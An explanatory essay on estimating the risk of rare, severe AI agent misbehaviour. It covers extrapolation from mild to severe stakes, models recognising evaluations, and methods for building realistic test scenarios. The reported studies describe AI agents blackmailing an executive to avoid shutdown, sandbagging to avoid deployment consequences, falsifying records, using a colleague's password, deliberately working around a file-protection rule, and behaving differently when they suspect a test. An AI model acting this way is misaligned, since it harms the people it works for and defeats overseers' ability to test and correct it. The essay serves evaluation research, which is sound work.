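A forecast can accurately predict a test's results but not the behaviour the test is meant to measure. The misaligned-action forecasts predicted which option a model would pick in a synthetic question. Jones and colleagues caution that these answers might not reflect what the model does with more open-ended prompts.

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model's questionnaire answers are unlikely to represent the behaviour of agents built on it. In one of their examples, a model is told that it will be replaced tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. An agent in that situation would see office chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, a file browser, and an email about a new model version. It would have to work out that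 it was being replaced, and nobody would offer it a choice between copying itself and doing nothing.

They list four differences between chat models and agents that could change behaviour. An agent receives far more information, most of it irrelevant. It builds its actions out of many small steps. The environment responds to each step, so an early action affects what the agent faces later. The software around the model gives it memory and prompts it to plan. As evidence, they cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents.

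Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their arguments and evidence preliminary, and leave open whether questionnaire answers might predict agents' behaviour. Their objection applies to the questions, not to the Gumbel-tail method, which needs only a probability for each case. In principle, a tester could replace each question with a logged prefix and measure how often the agent's next action is destructive. This would remove much of the difference in inputs and actions, but replaying one action would still leave out the later interaction.

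### Raising only the stakes

None of this shows whether behaviour in mild situations predicts behaviour in severe ones. Testers can study that with a graded design, which keeps a scenario fixed and changes only the stakes.

Suppose an operator tells an agent to ask before deleting any table, and a user then asks it to free up disk space. The agent finds a large table that nobody has opened for a year. The tester writes four versions:

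| Level | What the table contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Test data that a script can regenerate |
| 2 | A week of visitor statistics |
| 3 | The only copy of a year's customer orders |
| 4 | The only copy of patients' medication records |

The request, the agent's permissions and the length of the prefix stay the same at every level. The right action also stays the same, because the operator's rule covers every table. Without the rule, deleting the test data at level 1 would be reasonable, so a difference in behaviour between the levels might only show that the agent had understood the situation.

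A forecast based on severity levels depends on which levels the tester chose, and nothing guarantees that they are evenly spaced. Suppose the agent deletes the table in 8%, 4% and 2% of runs at the first three levels. Continuing the pattern gives 1% at the fourth level, the medication records. If the tester had added another level between 3 and 4, the same method would give 0.5% for the medication records. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem because they extrapolate over the number of prompts, which is a real quantity, and the theory predicts how the highest score should change with it.

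Researchers have also graded other features of a situation. *PropensityBench* (2025) puts agents under several kinds of pressure, such as a lack of time, and describes 11 levels of each, from none to the most severe imaginable. This can show when an agent starts to misbehave, but more pressure doesn't necessarily mean higher stakes, since a rushed agent may still be doing something trivial.

### What happens when more is at stake

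*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models on scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. Each scenario had a low-stakes and a high-stakes version, and the same professional rule applied to both. Three language models judged whether the actions the 12 models recommended were appropriate. The average score was 83.4% at low stakes and 93.7% at high stakes, so on average a mild test would understate how well the models do in severe cases.

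The average combines large differences in both directions. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi scored each model separately at high and low stakes for each combination of profession and value, which gave 144 pairs of scores. In 43 pairs, the two scores differed by more than 20 percentage points. The models did better at high stakes in 38 of these and worse in the other five.

One possible reason, based on the medical scenarios, is that models seemed more inclined to disclose information when the stakes rose. Disclosure is right when a patient is owed the truth but wrong when the doctor has to keep a secret. At high stakes, Llama 3.1 70B scored far better on medical honesty, while ten of the 12 models scored worse on medical confidentiality. Gemma 3 27B's medical confidentiality score fell from 92.5% at low stakes to 30.0% at high stakes, so a low-stakes test alone would have been a poor predictor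 of its high-stakes behaviour.

These are recommendations in short written scenarios, and no doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the reference answers. The overall gap between high and low stakes was similar with each of the three judges, but one of the most striking results, for secrets in national security, disappeared with one of them.

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated dilemmas. Each agent had six tools, three compliant and three harmful, and a second model described the results of its actions. In one scenario type, a coding agent could disable system warnings to cover up an error. A run counted as misaligned if the agent ended it with a harmful action.

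The rate was 70.3% when lives or major losses were at stake and 88.2% when the consequence was a minor fine. The share of runs in which the agent first took another harmful action to prepare rose from 33.5% in the high-stakes case to 58.8% in the minor-fine case. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models break rules more readily when the consequences seem minor.

| Result | Low stakes | High stakes |
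|---|---|---|
| Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi: appropriate actions, all scenarios | 83.4% | 93.7% |
| Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi: Llama 3.1 70B, medical honesty | 8.8% | 100% |
| Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi: Gemma 3 27B, medical confidentiality | 92.5% | 30.0% |
| Wang and colleagues: runs ending in a harmful action | 88.2% | 70.3% |

Wang and colleagues designed their dilemmas to provoke misbehaviour, so we can infer little from the rates about ordinary use. Their severity levels also involve different kinds of consequence, since a fine is a penalty for breaking a rule and a death is a harm to somebody else. Other details of the prompt affected the misbehaviour rate about as much as the stakes did. The rate fell from 70.3% to 57.6% when the agent was told that it was responsible for the outcome, and rose to 76.9% when it was told that the user was responsible.

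Whether dishonesty becomes more or less common as stakes rise can also depend on the kind of dishonesty. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared ratings of stakes with how often Llama-3.3-70B was deceptive. Deception was more common at higher stakes in two datasets. In a third, where the model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor, deception was less common at higher stakes because the model was more likely to report larger violations. The scenarios in these datasets also differed in other ways, and the paper calls the relationship "still very unclear".

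The type of consequence may matter as much as its size. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) attached consequences to bets that models made on behalf of AI systems. The consequence was either steering, which directly alters a model's behaviour, or a loss of computing hardware. Some models, including Claude Opus 5, became more cautious. Several models reacted more strongly to steering, while others treated both consequences alike. The results can't establish whether the models believed the stakes were real.

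In any experiment that compares mild and severe scenarios, a model may be careful in the severe ones because it takes the danger seriously, or because an extreme scenario looks like a test. Either way, the results give no general rule for estimating the misbehaviour rate in severe cases from the rate in mild ones.

### Near misses and fatal accidents

Road safety engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Serious crashes at any one junction are too rare to wait for, so engineers film the junction and record near misses. One common measure is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, which is zero in a collision.

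Suppose that in a month, 1,000 gaps are shorter than three seconds, 100 are shorter than two seconds and 10 are shorter than one second. The count falls by a factor of ten with each second, so extending the pattern to zero seconds, when a crash occurs, gives a forecast of about one crash a month. In 2006, Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko applied extreme value theory to such gaps at junctions with traffic lights.

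Predicting crashes from near misses works better than extrapolating from one level of stakes to another, because near misses and crashes lie on the same physical scale, the gap between vehicles. For an AI agent, a similar near miss would be drafting a command to delete a database and then cancelling it. But the gap predicts only how often vehicles will collide. Whether anyone dies also depends on the vehicles' speed and on who is in the way.

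Predicting fatal accidents from minor ones is more controversial. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention* that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle, which many have taken to mean that preventing minor accidents will prevent a proportionate number of fatal ones.

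Critics object that small and fatal accidents often have different causes. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel investigated safety at the company's American refineries. It concluded that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of explosions and leaks. The rates had fallen because fewer people were tripping and cutting themselves, which had little to do with whether a tower would overfill with fuel.

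Heinrich's idea is more plausible within a single type of accident. If people keep slipping on the same ladder, it may be a matter of luck whether someone gets a bruise or breaks their neck, and fixing the ladder prevents both. Similarly, if an agent never checks what is in a folder before emptying it, whether it destroys scratch files or the only backup depends on what the folder contains. Its record with scratch files is then good evidence of how it would treat the backup.

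### When extrapolation fails

A forecast based on mild failures is unreliable if the severe ones have a different cause. Suppose an agent deletes unimportant files in 5% of runs out of carelessness, and deletes error records in 0.1% of runs to make its own results look better. If the developer trains it to check files before deleting them, the careless deletions might fall to 0.5% of runs. A forecast that assumes a fixed ratio between the two would then put the deliberate deletions at 0.01%, but their rate may not have changed. Reading transcripts of both kinds of failure can help show whether they have a common cause, although there may be too few severe examples to compare.

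Behaviour can also change abruptly at a threshold. In a mathematical model by Wang and colleagues, an agent breaks a rule exactly when the gain exceeds a fixed internal penalty. A tester could run thousands of tests with gains below the penalty, find no failures, and learn nothing about how the agent behaves when the gain is larger. Real AI models are less consistent, but one that misbehaved only when it rated its chance of being detected as very low would cause the same problem.

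Training can break the connection between mild and severe failures. Developers find common, mild failures first and train the model to avoid them. This lowers the highest scores in the next test set, and therefore the forecast, but a rare kind of prompt that never appeared in training may be as dangerous as before. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that even safety training that lowers every score by the same factor can leave the forecast too low, because it doesn't change the shape of the distribution. Developers should therefore be wary of using earlier models to judge how mild failures relate to severe ones, especially if the new model has had more training against the mild ones.

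Finally, the model may detect that more is at stake and behave differently. In the graded experiments, behaviour sometimes improved and sometimes worsened as the stakes rose, so a tester can't assume that a forecast from mild cases will overstate the risk.

Testers can partly check an extrapolation before they rely on it. In the example with four tables, they could forecast the result at level 3 from levels 1 and 2, then run level 3 and compare. A bad forecast at level 3 is a good reason not to trust one at level 4, while a good forecast is weaker evidence because the behaviour might still change between levels 3 and 4.

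Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts of different strengths in their password game. When the test set contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment set contained the stronger ones, the squared error was about 4.5 times as large as before. Training the model on the same uneven split largely fixed the problem, but it required examples of the stronger prompts. A developer who wants to correct a forecast for severe situations this way therefore needs examples of such situations, and someone has to write them if the logs contain none.

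## Do scenarios written to fill the gaps still show how a model would really behave?

If no logged conversation shows an agent deciding whether to pay an invoice, somebody has to write one. A grid of attributes can tell testers which situations to write, but the model may notice that they are artificial. This creates a conflict between coverage and realism:

1. Usage logs lack many of the situations where misbehaviour would do the most harm, so people or models have to write them.
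2. A written situation can look like a test.
3. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use.
4. Test results may therefore be least reliable for the most dangerous situations, even if the test set covers all of them.

Searching more logs can fill some of these gaps, but it can't cover tools that nobody has used yet, and it isn't an option for outside testers who have no private logs. Some scenarios therefore have to be written. How much they distort the results depends on how often models recognise written tests and how much they change their behaviour when they do.

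### How large could the error be?

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it believes a dangerous situation is real, and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs of a constructed scenario, the tester will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.9%. If it would suspect a test in only 5% of real cases, the true rate is about 9.6%, five times higher. In general:

measured rate − true rate = (s₁ − s₂) × (m₁ − m₂)

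Here s₁ is how often the model suspects it is being tested in the written version, and s₂ is how often it would in the real situation. The misbehaviour rate is m₁ when the model suspects a test and m₂ when it doesn't.

The error disappears if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or if the real situation would make it just as suspicious. The second condition is plausible, since in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations Claude Mythos 5 concluded that a real company's systems were part of a simulation. If the model in the example would suspect a test in half of all real cases, the true rate would be 5.5%, and the measured rate would be about a third of that instead of a fifth. The tester therefore needs to know how suspicious the model would be in a real emergency, which is hard to judge from its behaviour in ordinary chats.

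The formula assumes that the written and real situations differ only in how suspicious they make the model, but written scenarios can also make misbehaviour too easy. Anthropic admitted this about its 2025 blackmail experiments, in a passage Willison quotes on his weblog. The prompts had placed many important facts side by side, whereas an agent in a real company would have to find them among thousands of irrelevant emails.

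### How easily do models recognise tests?

Williams and colleagues looked for three signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They also used monitors to check whether the model's reasoning said it was in an alignment test, and whether it considered how someone might be watching or grading it. OpenAI calls this last kind of reasoning metagaming.

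| Source of transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoned about oversight | Said it was in an alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
| Replayed ChatGPT traffic | 5.12% | 0.076% | 0.007% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 61.9% | 26.8% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 76.0% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 29.1% | 0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.5% | 0% |

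Scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against the people who oversee it. Reward-hacking tests check whether it cheats to get a good score. Across all the traditional tests, including two others that OpenAI keeps private, the detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests. Its reasoning suggests it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled as tests came mostly from people trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments.

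The 62% figure for reasoning about oversight isn't typical of the 15 datasets it pools. One dataset, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and had a rate of 96%. The rate in the other 14 datasets combined was about 11%, and in three of them it was zero. Even 11% is about 90 times the rate in real traffic, but testers can't assume that every written alignment test makes a model reason about oversight.

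The detector labelled more than 99% of runs as tests in each of those 15 datasets, including the three where the model never reasoned about oversight. A model can therefore recognise a test when asked, even if it doesn't mention the test while working. It might also notice during the task and not say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models and found that the activations differed between test and deployment prompts in all six.

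Tests were harder to spot in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. In random pairs of one test and one real transcript, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The gap may be smaller partly because 44% of the real transcripts were agent runs, which look more like coding tests than ordinary ChatGPT conversations do.

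Before a release, replay may also be a little easier to detect than OpenAI's 5.1% suggests. That figure comes from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue conversations that an older model began. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real transcript accounts for 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seems. Transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 seemed the most real to every model that judged them. Such differences remained even when the judging model rewrote the last nine messages.

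### High stakes or artificial format?

In OpenAI's comparison, the real traffic was mostly mundane, while the alignment tests were both artificial and high-stakes, so comparing them doesn't show whether the format or the stakes made the tests recognisable. The detector also recognised almost all of the mathematics questions, in which nothing is at stake, so an artificial format is enough to make a test recognisable. Researchers need real high-stakes transcripts to find out whether high stakes are enough too.

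In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real usage, and asked it to pick out the test. Their realism win rate is the share of pairs the judge gets wrong. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge did no better than guessing.

The scenarios came from Petri, an automated tool in which an auditor model plays the user and invents the results of every command the tested model runs. In one group of scenarios, a coding agent had to fix a bug but was given a test that no honest solution could pass and told not to edit the tests. The win rate was 4.6% when the auditor made everything up, and 32.8% when it could copy from real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

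The same materials barely helped in a scenario where the model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent this, and the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more realistic detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The events in the story did more to reveal that this was a test than the made-up surroundings did.

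Kissane and colleagues then showed the judge pairs in which both transcripts were real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged ordinary coding sessions the most realistic, conversations with unusual or vulnerable users less so, and harmful requests the least. This ranking is rough because there were only ten transcripts of each kind. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so the kinds of transcripts that are judged unrealistic may vary by model.

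| | Little at stake | Harmful or high-stakes content |
|---|---|---|
| Real transcript | 5.4% of ChatGPT traffic labelled as tests (Williams and colleagues) | Harmful chats seemed less real than ordinary coding sessions (Kissane and colleagues) |
| Written test | Over 99% of mathematics questions labelled as tests (Williams and colleagues) | Over 99% of scheming tests labelled as tests (Williams and colleagues) |

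Either feature can therefore make a situation look like a test. A real emergency would also raise some suspicion, so comparing written emergencies with ordinary traffic exaggerates the problem, though it is hard to say by how much. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered real harmful requests, they mentioned being in a test only about 1% of the time, though they may have suspected it more often. Those requests were also chats, and a model might react differently as an agent with full rights over a live system.

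### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers gave models harmless goals in fictional companies, then confronted them with a plan to replace them or a change in the company's direction. In one scenario, an agent with access to company email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from every developer in the study sometimes resorted to behaviour such as blackmail or leaking secrets.

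In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test or real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it labeled the situation real, and in 6.5% of those where it labeled the situation a test.

That gap is large, but the runs were grouped by what the model itself wrote about whether the situation was real. Believing that the executive was real may have made the model more willing to blackmail him, which would be a serious problem for testers. Or a model already inclined towards blackmail may have been more likely to write that the situation was real. The instruction also made the model consider whether the situation was real, which it might not have done otherwise.

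Experiments that change a model's internal activity avoid this sorting problem. Li and colleagues cite several, including Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers found the internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and strengthening or weakening them changed how the models behaved on safety tests. This is better evidence that recognition affects behaviour, although altering those patterns might also change something else that influences it.

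Other results from 2026, however, suggest that a model can recognise a test without acting differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites a study by Nayan and colleagues, which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But the paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

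Kissane and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated when they made their tests more realistic. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the more realistic tests, but the uncertainty was large. Neither result is very reassuring, because even the better tests fooled the judge in only a third of pairs. The researchers point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is, or isn't, in a test.

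Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, either. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) followed the company's o3 model through training and found that reasoning about oversight accompanied both good and bad behaviour. In one test, the model could deliberately do badly to avoid consequences for its deployment. Between a late stage of training and release, its reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test about falsifying records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the same period, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well in the second test or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

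A model can also recognise a test and misjudge what the testers want. OpenAI describes a model that knows it is in an alignment test but concludes that it should follow dangerous instructions, because it expects a reward for obedience. Li and colleagues note that a model may also misbehave because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A tester therefore can't correct for recognition by scaling every measured rate by the same factor.

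### Changing one fact in a real transcript

A model can recognize a test from its setting or its story, so several methods use a real setting and as little invented material as possible. The smallest change is to edit one fact in the beginning of a logged interaction.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent finds a large folder of customer records. The log shows that last night's backup succeeded. The tester changes the log so that the last successful backup was 14 months ago. Deleting the folder would now permanently destroy more than a year of records, whereas in the original the backup could restore everything except recent changes. The tester replays both versions many times, and any difference in behaviour must come from the edit.

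The edit has to be consistent with the rest of the prefix. If the agent said earlier that "everything is backed up anyway", or a later command lists last night's backup file, the tester has to change those lines too. It is easy to miss one in a prefix with thousands of lines. A missed line may make the model suspicious, or lead it to delete the folder because it thinks a backup exists.

Raising the stakes can also change how much the model thinks about being tested. OpenAI saw a related effect with o3. When the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold on some questions would block its deployment, its reasoning about the evaluation increased over the course of training. The increase disappeared when OpenAI changed one sentence so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment instead. Someone who edits a prefix should therefore use a detector to check how much both versions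 look like a test. If the edited one looks much more like a test, the difference in behaviour may not be due to the stakes alone.

Changing a few facts in a real session preserves nearly everything else about it, including the user's spelling mistakes and the irrelevant files. But this method can only produce situations that are close to one already in the logs. For example, a small edit can't turn a conversation about recipes into one where an agent manages a pension fund.

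### Continuing a real session

A tester can reach more situations by keeping the start of a real session and writing what happens next. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, did this with 100 public sessions of Claude Code. A model chose a natural place to cut each session. An auditor model then wrote the next user messages and tool results, for at most three exchanges, and steered the agent towards one of three situations:

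- The agent's own password doesn't work, but a colleague's password is in a nearby file.
- The agent has to change a file that turns out to be write-protected.
- The user asks only questions and never requests a change.

Three models each went through all 100 sessions in every situation, for 900 runs in total. The researchers measured realism on 90 of these runs, from ten of the sessions. The continued sessions had a realism win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that the auditor wrote from scratch. In five of the 900 runs, the model questioned whether something was artificial, but it never said outright that it was in a test.

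These figures are encouraging for a method that needs no private data, but the judge saw the whole transcript. The sessions had a median length of eight turns, so the real beginning made up much of what the judge read. A model under test has to respond to the newest messages, which are invented. The agent in these sessions was also a Claude model, while the models under test came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Lim and Neo didn't measure whether these models detected that they hadn't written the earlier agent messages.

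Realism also made the situation harder to reach. In several runs, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's password. The auditor had instructions to observe rather than force the issue, and the researchers accepted that some runs would never present the temptation. This makes the results harder to interpret. The three models used the colleague's credentials in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. If only a third of the runs had revealed the credentials, a count of 6 would mean that the model misbehaved in 18% of the runs where it had the chance. Testers should therefore count how many runs reached the situation as well as how many ended in misbehaviour.

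In the write-protected file scenario, the models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, but they may have thought that the file's permissions were broken. The researchers changed one fact and repeated the test, adding a project rule that prohibited editing protected files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then never got around the protection, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, it acknowledged the rule and decided that it needed to "work around it".

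The method can reach any situation that might plausibly follow within a few turns of ordinary coding work, but all three situations here are fairly mild. A sudden instruction to transfer a company's savings would depart much further from the real session, and the win rates don't show whether a continuation like that would still look real.

### Replaying agent runs with simulated tools

Testing what an agent does after its next action requires tools that respond. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model invent the tool results when they replayed runs by OpenAI's own employees. They gave this simulator four aids:

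- **The original run.** If the new agent runs a command that the old one also ran, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce failures such as a service that was briefly unavailable, which often lead agents to misbehave.
- **The code as it was.** The simulator can run many commands on a copy of the codebase from that time and return the real output.
- **Past tool results.** A searchable collection of calls and responses from other runs shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
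- **Read-only network access.** The simulator can look up what a service contains but can't change it.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the start of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the four aids, and 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, when it used all of them. Each aid the team tested seemed to help on its own. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulated replays of its own runs as in the real ones.

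The simulation is weakest when the new model does something very different from the old one. In the database example, the old agent stopped to ask about an unused table, so the log has no record of what happens when an agent deletes it. Read-only access can't show that either. If the new agent does delete the table, the simulator has to make up the result, which is the part the tester cares about most. A win rate of 49.5% across mostly routine coding work is weak evidence of how realistic the simulation is in such cases.

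Simulated tools let a tester see what the agent does after a bad action, such as whether it admits to deleting the table, hides the deletion or tries to restore the data. They don't add new kinds of situation to the logs, but a tester could have the simulator return a rare result, such as an empty backup server. That would make a routine session dangerous without editing the prefix.

### Having a model write the whole scenario

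Automated tools can write test scenarios for almost any situation a tester can describe. Anthropic released one such open-source tool, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bloom, another of its open-source tools, generates many scenarios to test for one behaviour. Both can simulate putting an agent in charge of a hospital's records or a pension fund, even if nobody has done so in real life.

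Written scenarios can also reveal failures that older tests no longer show. Later Claude models do much better on the original blackmail tests, but a follow-up on Anthropic's research blog explored a wide range of new simulated workplaces and still found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

Everything in a scenario written to fill a gap is invented unless the tester supplies something real. Real codebases and system prompts helped in Kissane and colleagues' coding tests. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* goes further by running the agent inside the actual software of products such as Claude Code, with their real instructions and tools. Such choices can affect the results, since what an automated auditor elicits can be sensitive to the background material it receives (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026).

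Making simulated users sound more human improves realism less than one might expect. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a test in which a model that had seen many real prompts wrote the user's messages. The scenarios checked whether the assistant would tell people what they wanted to hear. The win rate for the first message rose from 23% to 47%, but whole conversations were no more convincing than before. The judge still pointed to the harmful subject matter and to how tidily each conversation developed, commenting on one simulated crisis that real people in distress rarely follow such a neat story.

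| Method | What stays real | What someone invents | Rare situations it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with simulated tools | The session up to the cut, and often the code | Results of new commands | Those already in the logs, including what happens after a bad action |
| Edited transcript | Everything except one fact | That fact and every mention of it | Those a few facts away from a logged case |
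| Continued session | The session up to the cut | Later user messages and tool results | Those that could follow within a few turns |
| Automated writer with real materials | System prompt, tools and code | The task, the user and the events | Almost any that a tester can describe |
| Automated writer alone | Nothing | Everything | Almost any that a tester can describe |

Win rates from different studies can't be used to rank these methods. Scenarios that Petri wrote without real materials had a win rate of 4.6% in Kissane and colleagues' study and 29% in Lim and Neo's. The two studies used different judges, scenarios and real transcripts, and a weaker judge is easier to fool.

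### The selection trap

A realism judge can filter out scenarios that look fake because they are badly written, but may also reject well-written ones because they describe something unusual. In June 2026, for example, a reviewer might well have rejected a scenario describing the attack on Hugging Face, which happened the following month.

Scoring rules can build in a bias against unusual situations. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a rubric that gives only 4 to 6 points out of 10 to situations that seem "somewhat contrived but could potentially occur in reality". Most real emergencies would fit that description. Petri has an optional filter that makes the auditor rewrite messages that seem unrealistic. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* leaves the filter off by default and sets the minimum score at 0.6 when it's on. Rewriting may fix a clumsy message, but it could also turn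 an emergency into a minor inconvenience.

Human reviewers face the same difficulty. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), reviewers removed machine-written scenarios that seemed unrealistic, and other people later rated the rest 4.10 out of 5 for realism on average. The paper calls edge cases essential but says they "naturally score lower on plausibility". A high average can therefore mean that the scenarios are well written or that few extreme ones are left.

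Suppose a team writes 100 emergencies and a judge accepts 30 as realistic. If the same judge would accept only 35 of 100 real emergencies, the written ones are nearly as convincing as real ones, even if they look badly written compared with routine scenarios, of which it accepts 90 of 100. Discarding the 70 rejected emergencies would leave the team with the least dramatic ones, and a misbehaviour rate measured on those may not apply to the rest.

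The judge should therefore compare a written emergency with real emergencies, even if there are only a few. The study of simulated chat users made a similar comparison, using 25 real conversations in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. The judge often cited harmful content as a reason to doubt that a conversation was real, but it did so for real conversations too. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, it rarely cited an overly neat story. Writers should therefore fix overly neat stories, but they need not reject a scenario because its subject matter is harmful.

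Discarding individual runs is risky too. If a tester dropped every run of Anthropic's blackmail experiment in which the model said it was being tested, the misbehaviour rate in the rest would be 55.1%, but that figure would apply only to runs selected by the model's own statements. Revising scenarios until the model stops mentioning tests can also mislead, because the model may still suspect one. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes revising scenarios in this way. Its developers expected the added realism to reduce unspoken suspicion as well, but a drop in spoken suspicion alone can't confirm that.

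Running the rejected scenarios as a separate group is safer than discarding them. If the model misbehaves about equally often in both groups, the filter makes little difference to the estimate. If the rates differ, the tester should report both and read the transcripts to find out whether the model was reacting to clumsy writing or to the emergency.

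## How can evidence from ordinary traffic and rare situations be combined into one risk estimate?

A tester can estimate expected harm by multiplying how often a situation occurs in the logs by how often the model misbehaves in written scenarios of that situation, then weighting the result by a judgement of how bad each failure would be. Each of these three factors is uncertain in a different way.

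### A worked example

Suppose a product handles a billion conversations a month. In one of every 100,000, an agent has full rights over a live database with no backup, which makes 10,000 such situations a month. The tester runs 300 constructed scenarios of this kind, and the model never deletes the database. By the rule of three, the conditional misbehaviour rate is below 1% with 95% confidence:

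1 billion × 1/100,000 × 1% = 100 failures a month

A model could therefore pass all 300 tests and still lose as many as 100 databases a month. To lower that limit to one a month, the tester would need 30,000 tests without a failure.

Now suppose that in 90 of the 300 runs, the model's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. Good behaviour in those runs is weak evidence about real use. If the tester excludes them, 210 runs remain, and the limit rises to 3 ÷ 210 = 1.43%, or about 143 failures a month. The tester should set this exclusion rule before seeing the results, because it is tempting to excuse a failure when the model's reasoning refers to the test.

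OpenAI made a similar adjustment when it replayed its employees' Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all the tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed awareness, Astra received about 57% fewer.

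### How uncertain is the result?

The exposure rate is also an estimate. If the tester found ten of these situations in a million logged conversations, the true rate could be as high as 1.7 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two upper limits gives 170 failures a month. This is too pessimistic, because both estimates would have to be far too low at once. A program can instead draw thousands of plausible pairs of the two rates, multiply each pair, and find the figure that 95% of the products fall below. Here that figure is about 110 failures a month, depending slightly on which values the tester considers plausible before seeing any data.

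The quality of the tests matters more. In the previous section's example, the true misbehaviour rate was five times the rate in constructed scenarios, because the model usually recognised them as tests. The 300 runs might also cover only 30 scenarios, with ten runs each. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the tester has only 30 independent results.

| Assumption | Upper limit on failures a month |
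|---|---|
| 300 independent, realistic tests and a known exposure rate | 100 |
| The same, but with exposure estimated from ten logged cases | about 110 |
| 90 recognised tests set aside | 143 |
| True misbehaviour rate up to five times the tested rate | 500 |
| Only 30 independent results | 950 |

People may disagree even more about the harm. If one expert puts the average cost of a lost database at $20,000 and another at $500,000, then 100 failures cost between $2 million and $50 million a month. The tester should report both figures, because averaging them would hide the disagreement.

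### Several rare situations at once

Most products have many kinds of dangerous situation, and adding up a separate limit for each overstates the total. Suppose there are 20 kinds, each as common as the database situation, and the model passes all 300 tests of each. Each kind then has a limit of 1%, or 100 failures a month, and the 20 limits add up to 2,000. But a model that failed 1% of the time in every kind would have failed about 60 of the 6,000 tests. Passing all 6,000 puts the average failure rate below 0.05%. Across 200,000 situations a month, that is 100 failures, the same limit as for one kind alone.

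If the kinds differ in frequency or harm, the limit on total harm is:

3 × the largest value of (situations a month × harm per failure ÷ number of tests)

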